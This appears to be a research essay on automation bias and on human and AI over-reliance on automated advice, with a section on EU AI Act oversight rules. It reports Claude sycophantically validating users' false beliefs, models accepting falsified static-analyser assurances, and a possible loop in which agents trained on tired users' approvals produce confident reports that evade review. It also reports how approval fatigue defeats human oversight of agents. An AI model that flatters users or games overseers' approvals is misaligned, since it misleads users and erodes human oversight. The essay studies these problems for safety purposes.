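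Shaw and Nave consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors of omission and commission. They say that someone who surrenders stops deliberating altogether and may come to see the machine's reasoning as their own. Their experiments recorded whether people gave the chatbot's answer, which does not establish that people stopped deliberating or adopted its reasoning. Following a wrong answer is an ordinary commission error, and a person who did so might have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

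A chatbot can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle, and chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

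A later experiment also measured confidence. Without AI, people rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 and their score fell to 10%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. People declined to answer 1% of the time with the advice, compared with 35% without it.

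Financial incentives made little difference to this willingness to answer. In some versions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". Even when the researchers reminded them of this before every question, participants with AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without.

Under these rules, anyone who is more than 50% sure gains on average by answering. Participants who believed that the chatbot was usually right were therefore sensible to answer, but their belief was mistaken. It would have been less mistaken with a better model, since Marcoccia and colleagues report that several leading models frequently answered all but the hardest question correctly. Participants who did not remember the film also had no evidence against the chatbot. The experiments are therefore better evidence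 of how people judge the limits of their knowledge than of automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense.

### Confidence, length and agreement

A model's wording affects how much people believe its answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with different explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. They were less confident when the explanation expressed doubt and more confident when it was long, though the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

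A model's expressions of doubt are useful only if they are more frequent when it is wrong. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, when the AI systems and the human players disagreed, the systems' stated confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence and another answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. The players had already thought of nitrogen and kept it, but someone who went only by the higher number would have wrongly chosen carbon.

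Players also looked for the wrong signs in explanations. An AI system was more likely to be right when its explanation was coherent and showed a good understanding of the question, but quotations and superficial similarity to the question influenced players. An explanation can therefore make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them judge it.

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and a user may take this agreement as confirmation. The AI systems that reinforced the quiz teams' wrong answers had reached those answers separately. A chatbot that has just read the user's opinion may only be repeating it, so its agreement can be even weaker evidence that the opinion is right.

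Developers' published guidelines ask models to avoid these effects. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision and not to be sycophantic. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude may write code for someone who doesn't want to learn to code. These guidelines don't show how well the models comply.

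### Beliefs and actions in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. These conversations came from ordinary use, whereas in experiments researchers choose the questions and usually plant the errors. Two of the study's four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to filter and rate the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

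They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
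| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so its rate for actions can be slightly higher than the rate of severe potential. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. If those rates hold across the whole sample, that is about 720 and 270 conversations in a week.

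These are probably underestimates, because a user who later regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the ratings are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who sees only the conversation also cannot always tell whether a user's suspicion about a partner or employer is false.

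Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by emphatically agreeing with the user, and rarely by fabricating outright. In some conversations, it validated elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". This differs from the usual form of automation bias because the user supplied the belief and then treated the model's agreement as evidence for it.

The distorted actions are closer to automation bias. Users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner or relative and sent its words unchanged. Some then wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. Anthropic emphasises that users actively sought these answers and that Claude provided them.

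Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They did so less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this harm, and a company that trains its models to earn good ratings could make it worse.

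### Approving an agent's actions

A person using an agent often approves actions instead of weighing advice. With a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the user sets a goal, and the agent asks for permission to run commands or change files. A Patriot battery's semi-automatic mode works the same way, but a coding agent may make dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

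Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to look harder at some decisions than others. They may also reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, which is easier to notice than a dangerous command.

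Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers by changing the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but none of their own work was at risk. The decline during a session looks like fatigue or habit, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to promote an automatic reviewer that replaces most of the requests. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, but the comparison doesn't count any safe commands it would have blocked by mistake.

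Adding the human testers to the automatic reviewer would have achieved little, because they rarely caught the commands it missed. They refused only six of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from newer users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved towards supervisory control, but the figures don't show whether they intervened at the right moments.

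Gor and colleagues' quiz study provides some evidence on when people intervene. Players could silence an AI teammate that was answering without consulting them. One team did this after its AI identified a "large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat" as Willy Wonka with 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Teams gained 79% of the points they could have won by silencing the AI at the perfect time, but 73% of their decisions came too late. The players found out immediately when an AI teammate was wrong, whereas a programmer may not discover an agent's mistake for weeks.

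Counting approvals and interruptions can miss what people have stopped thinking about. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described giving up their judgment over what the AI was doing and feeling disconnected from their work as a result. This emerged only when they wrote or talked about it in their own words, not in their answers to the survey's multiple-choice questions. Some had found ways to stay involved, such as making the AI work in small steps that they could test.

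### Oversight that degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies now design agents damages the human oversight they rely on. An agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can review them. Its user has to pursue a goal while also judging each step as an expert would and foreseeing possible harm. Most requests for approval are routine, so the user gets into the habit of approving them quickly. Over time, the user also does less of the work and loses the skill needed to spot mistakes.

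This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, but Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Those make careful review even less likely, so later approvals become an even worse guide to how well the agent did.

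The evidence for the steps of this argument is uneven. Anthropic's testers support the claim that people pay less attention during a long session. Evidence of lasting skill loss comes mostly from other work, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, and some of it is self-reported. Users' preference for potentially harmful conversations with Claude makes the feedback loop plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and present no experiment showing that it occurs. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so developers can apparently counteract the loop.

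Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to keep track of a plan in progress. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that tired people may not read them. The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. The researchers reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training agents on the approvals of inattentive users is a poor way to align them.

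The first reply is weaker than the other two. Adapting to agents will be harder than adapting to search engines because the two differ, but people may still manage it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often, which could mean that they are adapting or just that they give it more ambitious tasks.

The argument would be much weaker if people who had used agents for a year caught as many planted errors as newcomers and did equally well without the agent. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design, in which people start and stop using a tool at different times, could test this. To test the feedback loop, a developer could train one version of an agent on ordinary approvals and another on carefully checked ones, then see whether the first produced reports that made errors harder to notice. If it didn't, fatigue would still be a problem, but training would not be making it worse.

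The three objections do not fully address automatic review. If software catches far more dangerous commands than people do, a company can stop asking people to approve each command without assuming that its agents are well aligned. People would still have to decide what the agent should do and judge whether it did it, which requires the skills that Mitchell and colleagues fear people will lose.

### Language models that trust their tools

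Language models can also rely too much on other automated tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with models that look for security flaws in computer code. The models received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Each piece of code came in two versions, one with a real flaw and one in which a programmer had fixed it. The researchers falsified some of the notes to give either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that the check added by the fix was missing.

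The models could have checked the notes against the code. True notes barely helped them, but false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model, compared with true notes about the same operations, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

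Automation bias is a fair description of this behavior under Mosier and Skitka's definition, because the contrary evidence was within reach and the models often seem not to have looked for it. Accepting a false assurance is a commission error because the model follows a wrong statement, even though the result is a missed danger. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's false instructions to act, whereas the models questioned the alarms and accepted the reassurance.

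The explanations for automation bias in people apply less well to language models. Boredom and years of uneventful experience cannot explain what a model does when it examines a single piece of code. Applying Hawley's definition, unwarranted trust, would require deciding whether a language model has attitudes at all, which Liu and Gao's experiment cannot settle. The practical risk exists either way. Anthropic's automatic reviewer was as strict at the end of a long session as at the beginning, but such a reviewer could still approve a dangerous command if another program wrongly reported it as safe.

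## What reduces automation bias?

In experiments, several measures have made people follow fewer of a machine's wrong instructions. Omission errors are harder to prevent, and most remedies have failed in at least one setting. A remedy that helps people catch a machine's errors may also lead them to overrule more of its correct outputs.

### Warnings, prompts and a second person

Skitka tested several simple remedies in the second experiment of her report to NASA. The 144 students used the same flight simulator as before, with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Forty-eight students flew alone and the others flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems.

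Skitka told all the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second heard that they must. A third group heard that they must check and also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid those errors. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

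| What students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, plus a lesson on the two errors | 2.59 (43%) |

The lesson made a significant difference, but the order to check, the "Verify" prompt and the second crew member did not. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

The lesson may have worked because it told students to check and explained why. But they heard it just before they flew, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the effect would last through months of routine work. Skitka also reported only the two kinds of error, so the students who had the lesson may also have ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

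A careful person can check a wrong instruction from an automated aid. When the aid misses an event, there is no instruction to check, and the only protection is to keep watching the gauges as if there were no aid. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a citation that an AI system has invented, but nothing in the draft points to a binding precedent that the system left out. The lawyer can find it only by repeating the research that the system was supposed to save.

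The co-pilots may have failed to help because both students watched the same screen and read the same messages, so each could leave the watching to the other. Two people who work separately might do better, but the evidence is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one experiment in which a second searcher helped people find rare targets and another in which one did not.

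### Practice with a machine that fails

Another approach is to let people see the machine fail during training. In 2008, psychologists tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. Some participants saw the aid fail on rare occasions while learning to use it.

As in the prescribing experiment, the psychologists measured checking directly, by recording how much information people looked up before they accepted a recommendation. Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, though the training did not eliminate the problem. When the aid later gave false advice, the people who followed it tended to have checked too little.

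The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's idea of learned carelessness. Early errors did not make Beck and colleagues' online participants more careful, possibly because nobody pointed the errors out. In training, an instructor can make sure that trainees notice a failure. The US Army's decision to include incidents like those of 2003 in Patriot training follows the same logic.

The experiment had only 24 participants, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is. It also doesn't show how far the lesson applies to other kinds of failure. Someone who has seen an aid identify the wrong valve as faulty may learn to question its diagnoses but still not expect it to miss a leak.

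### Accountability

Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance did not reduce automation bias. But in an experiment with students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as tracking, did not have the same effect.

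It therefore seems to matter what people are held accountable for. A benefits officer whose manager counts the cases she closes each day has a reason to accept the computer's recommendations quickly. If the manager instead reviews a sample of her decisions for accuracy, the officer has a reason to check the recommendations. The researchers' instructions may have affected the pilots less than the students because the pilots' job already made them responsible for their passengers.

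Accountability can only help people who are already able to spot a system's errors. Payment and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, many of whom could solve the puzzles if they tried. Payment made little difference to Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, who mostly did not know the film details in question. Making such people more accountable would punish them for errors they could not detect, which is the problem Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes.

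### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting an answer as soon as it appears. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider an alternative diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues reported an early success in reducing overreliance on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

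Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The forcing designs made participants give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The experiment also included a design without AI. Each participant tried two designs. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
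| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Forcing also didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. People seem to have lost most of what they gained from resisting bad advice because they also made less use of good advice. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people answered about 72% of those correctly with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing.

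That trade-off could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice, but it would be less attractive with a more accurate system. If the AI had been wrong on one question in 20 and people had reacted the same way, forcing would have lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the complete answers of participants who scored high on this trait, but not of those who scored low. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex than designs that showed the AI's suggestion immediately. Those who liked a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chooses its design by user satisfaction may choose the one that encourages over-reliance.

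Cognitive forcing does not always work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, who arguably needed the help most.

A person who makes a judgment before seeing the machine's answer can compare the two, but if they differ, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. A physician who is unsure what a faint murmur means may take a disagreement as evidence of her own mistake, especially if the system has been right before. If the system later gets worse, she may not notice unless she learns the correct diagnoses or keeps a tally of disagreements. Software could keep that tally for her and detect a sudden rise.

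### Explanations

Explanations can make an AI system's wrong answers more persuasive, even though they should help people see why those answers are wrong. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial also did little to keep a biased model from misleading clinicians.

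In five studies with 731 participants, summarised by *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In a maze, for example, checking that a route drawn by the computer doesn't cross any walls is much easier than finding the way out. A paragraph defending a diagnosis may save no effort, because the reader still has to examine the patient to know whether the diagnosis is right.

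This agrees with the rule that checking is worthwhile more often when it takes less effort. It also suggests that designers should work less on making explanations convincing and more on making them quick to test. In an example from *AI Watchdog*, software that divided a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions improved people's ability to verify and correct the result. Showing only part of a solution, to make people think, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

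Citations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But physicians were also much more likely to give up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. A citation therefore helps only if the reader checks it closely enough to notice when the source does not support the answer.

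### Warnings about particular answers

A general warning that a machine makes mistakes does not indicate which answer to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

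Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings were an average from three language models of different families. Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because average accuracy doesn't indicate whether the system is right in a particular case. With the light, a busy doctor can focus on a few suspicious answers, which takes less effort than doubting all of them.

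A traffic light will look more useful in such a trial than in a hospital, because half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights mark actual errors. If only 5% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 135 red lights, and only 40 of those (30%) mark errors. Checking 135 cases to find 40 errors may still be well worth the time, but doctors would have to tolerate 95 false alarms, and the other ten errors would appear with a reassuring light.

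People can also over-rely on the light, since it is another automated aid. Three models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from similar medical texts. A doctor who sees them agree might be less careful than if she had seen only one recommendation.

### Planted errors

Airports have long dealt with a similar problem. Security officers look for bombs and guns in thousands of X-ray images that contain neither, and people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Many airports therefore project a stored image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag and tell the officer afterwards that it was a test. Under EU rules, officers who detect too few of these images have to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

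Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the search for real ones. Students looked for a letter T among letters resembling an L, and only 10% of the real trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the real trials. Their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%, so they did not improve simply by reporting a T more often.

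Other remedies for this problem have worked poorly. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which showing people the parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help, and making them wait before answering did not remove the effect. Their own results suggest that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

The improvement depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, they improved more at finding whichever letter was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew attention to similar shapes without making people inspect more of the display. An airport that planted mostly guns might therefore do little to improve how well its screeners detect explosives.

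Planted images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of planted images, but that rate may overstate their ability if flaws make some of the images easier to spot.

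These screeners and students searched without advice from a machine, so the results are not direct evidence about automation bias. But a good automated aid creates the same conditions, because it rarely fails. Planting faults that the aid does not report is also one of the few remedies aimed at omission errors, since it gives people a reason to keep looking when the aid reports nothing. Mitchell and colleagues propose planted errors for people who supervise AI agents.

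Planted errors can also measure how well people oversee a system. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. If every disagreement meant overruling the AI, they would reduce total errors only if the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. With a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would raise the error rate from 5% to 12.3%. An organisation that counted only the planted errors its staff caught would miss this, so it also has to record how often they reject correct outputs.

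A handful of planted errors gives only a rough measure. If a person catches 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The organisation must also make sure no planted error has real consequences, which is easier with a picture of a gun than with a wrong dose in a patient's record.

### Changing the division of work

Designers can also limit what the machine may do without a person. For example, Patriot's Weapon Safe control requires an operator's consent for a launch.

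Requiring approval for every action makes approval less protective, because it leads to the approval fatigue that Anthropic describes. A person's attention is better used when an agent can read files freely but needs approval before it deletes a database or sends a payment. This requires the designer to know in advance which actions are dangerous, but some harmful sequences consist of steps that each look harmless.

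Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add such interruptions at carefully chosen points and to help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They ask employers to train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades and give them regular practice without AI. Rotation and unaided practice are sensible responses to Bainbridge's arguments about monitoring and fading skills, but they take up working time, and Mitchell and colleagues propose them without having run a trial.

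Sometimes the best change is to remove the human check. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues for medical AI that works safely with minimal oversight from clinicians. Such systems could extend care to places with too few doctors. He wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require evaluations of how products would be used, and he wants experts to audit random samples after a product reaches the market.

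The case for this is strong when people overrule enough correct outputs to cancel out the benefit of catching errors. An audit can also be more careful than routine approval, because an expert with 300 cases can spend more time on each than a clinician with 30,000. The expert can also judge each case without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases, an auditor who caught every error in a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

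But an audit finds problems after they have affected patients, and a random sample may include very few people from a small group for whom the AI performs badly. Auditors would need a separate sample of patients over 80, for example, to discover that a model wrongly associates old age with pneumonia. Removing the check is therefore safer when errors are reversible and auditors deliberately examine the groups most at risk.

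### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal justice. The Act does not cover military systems such as Patriot. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system.

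These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The EU cited delays in preparing technical standards. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

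Skitka's lesson, the closest test of what awareness can achieve, reduced the share of wrong instructions that students followed from 64% to 43% but did not reduce omission errors. The students heard it in person minutes before the task, so a paragraph in a manual will probably achieve less. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. Requiring awareness is reasonable, but the evidence does not support relying on it as the main safeguard.

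In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to print a notice. They argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that work, because under Article 14 people must be able to oversee the system effectively.

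Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on the provider alone. A provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer that uses the system decides how many cases an official must handle and affects how tired she is. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that employers share the duty.

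Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that someone was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check when an official approved each case for signs of inattention. People may also disagree about which decision was correct. In one of their examples, an AI system selects 30% of female and 40% of male applicants for interview. This fails the provider's fairness threshold, but the employer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law may not follow that threshold. Planted errors would avoid part of this problem, because whoever plants them can choose clear mistakes.

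A provider that fears a fine may also encourage overseers to reject the system's outputs too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law might accept this to keep decisions under human control. But it may harm the people affected, for example when an official overrules a system that had correctly found an applicant eligible.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose 5% of matches are wrong, and each checker catches 60% of the wrong matches and rejects 2% of the correct ones. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, adding a second checker reduces wrong matches that get through from 2% of all cases to 0.8%, but increases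 correct matches that are rejected from 1.9% to 3.8%. Total errors rise, but the rule still makes sense if arresting the wrong person is sufficiently worse than missing the right one. The benefit shrinks if the same resemblance fools both checkers, or if the second knows that the first has confirmed the match.
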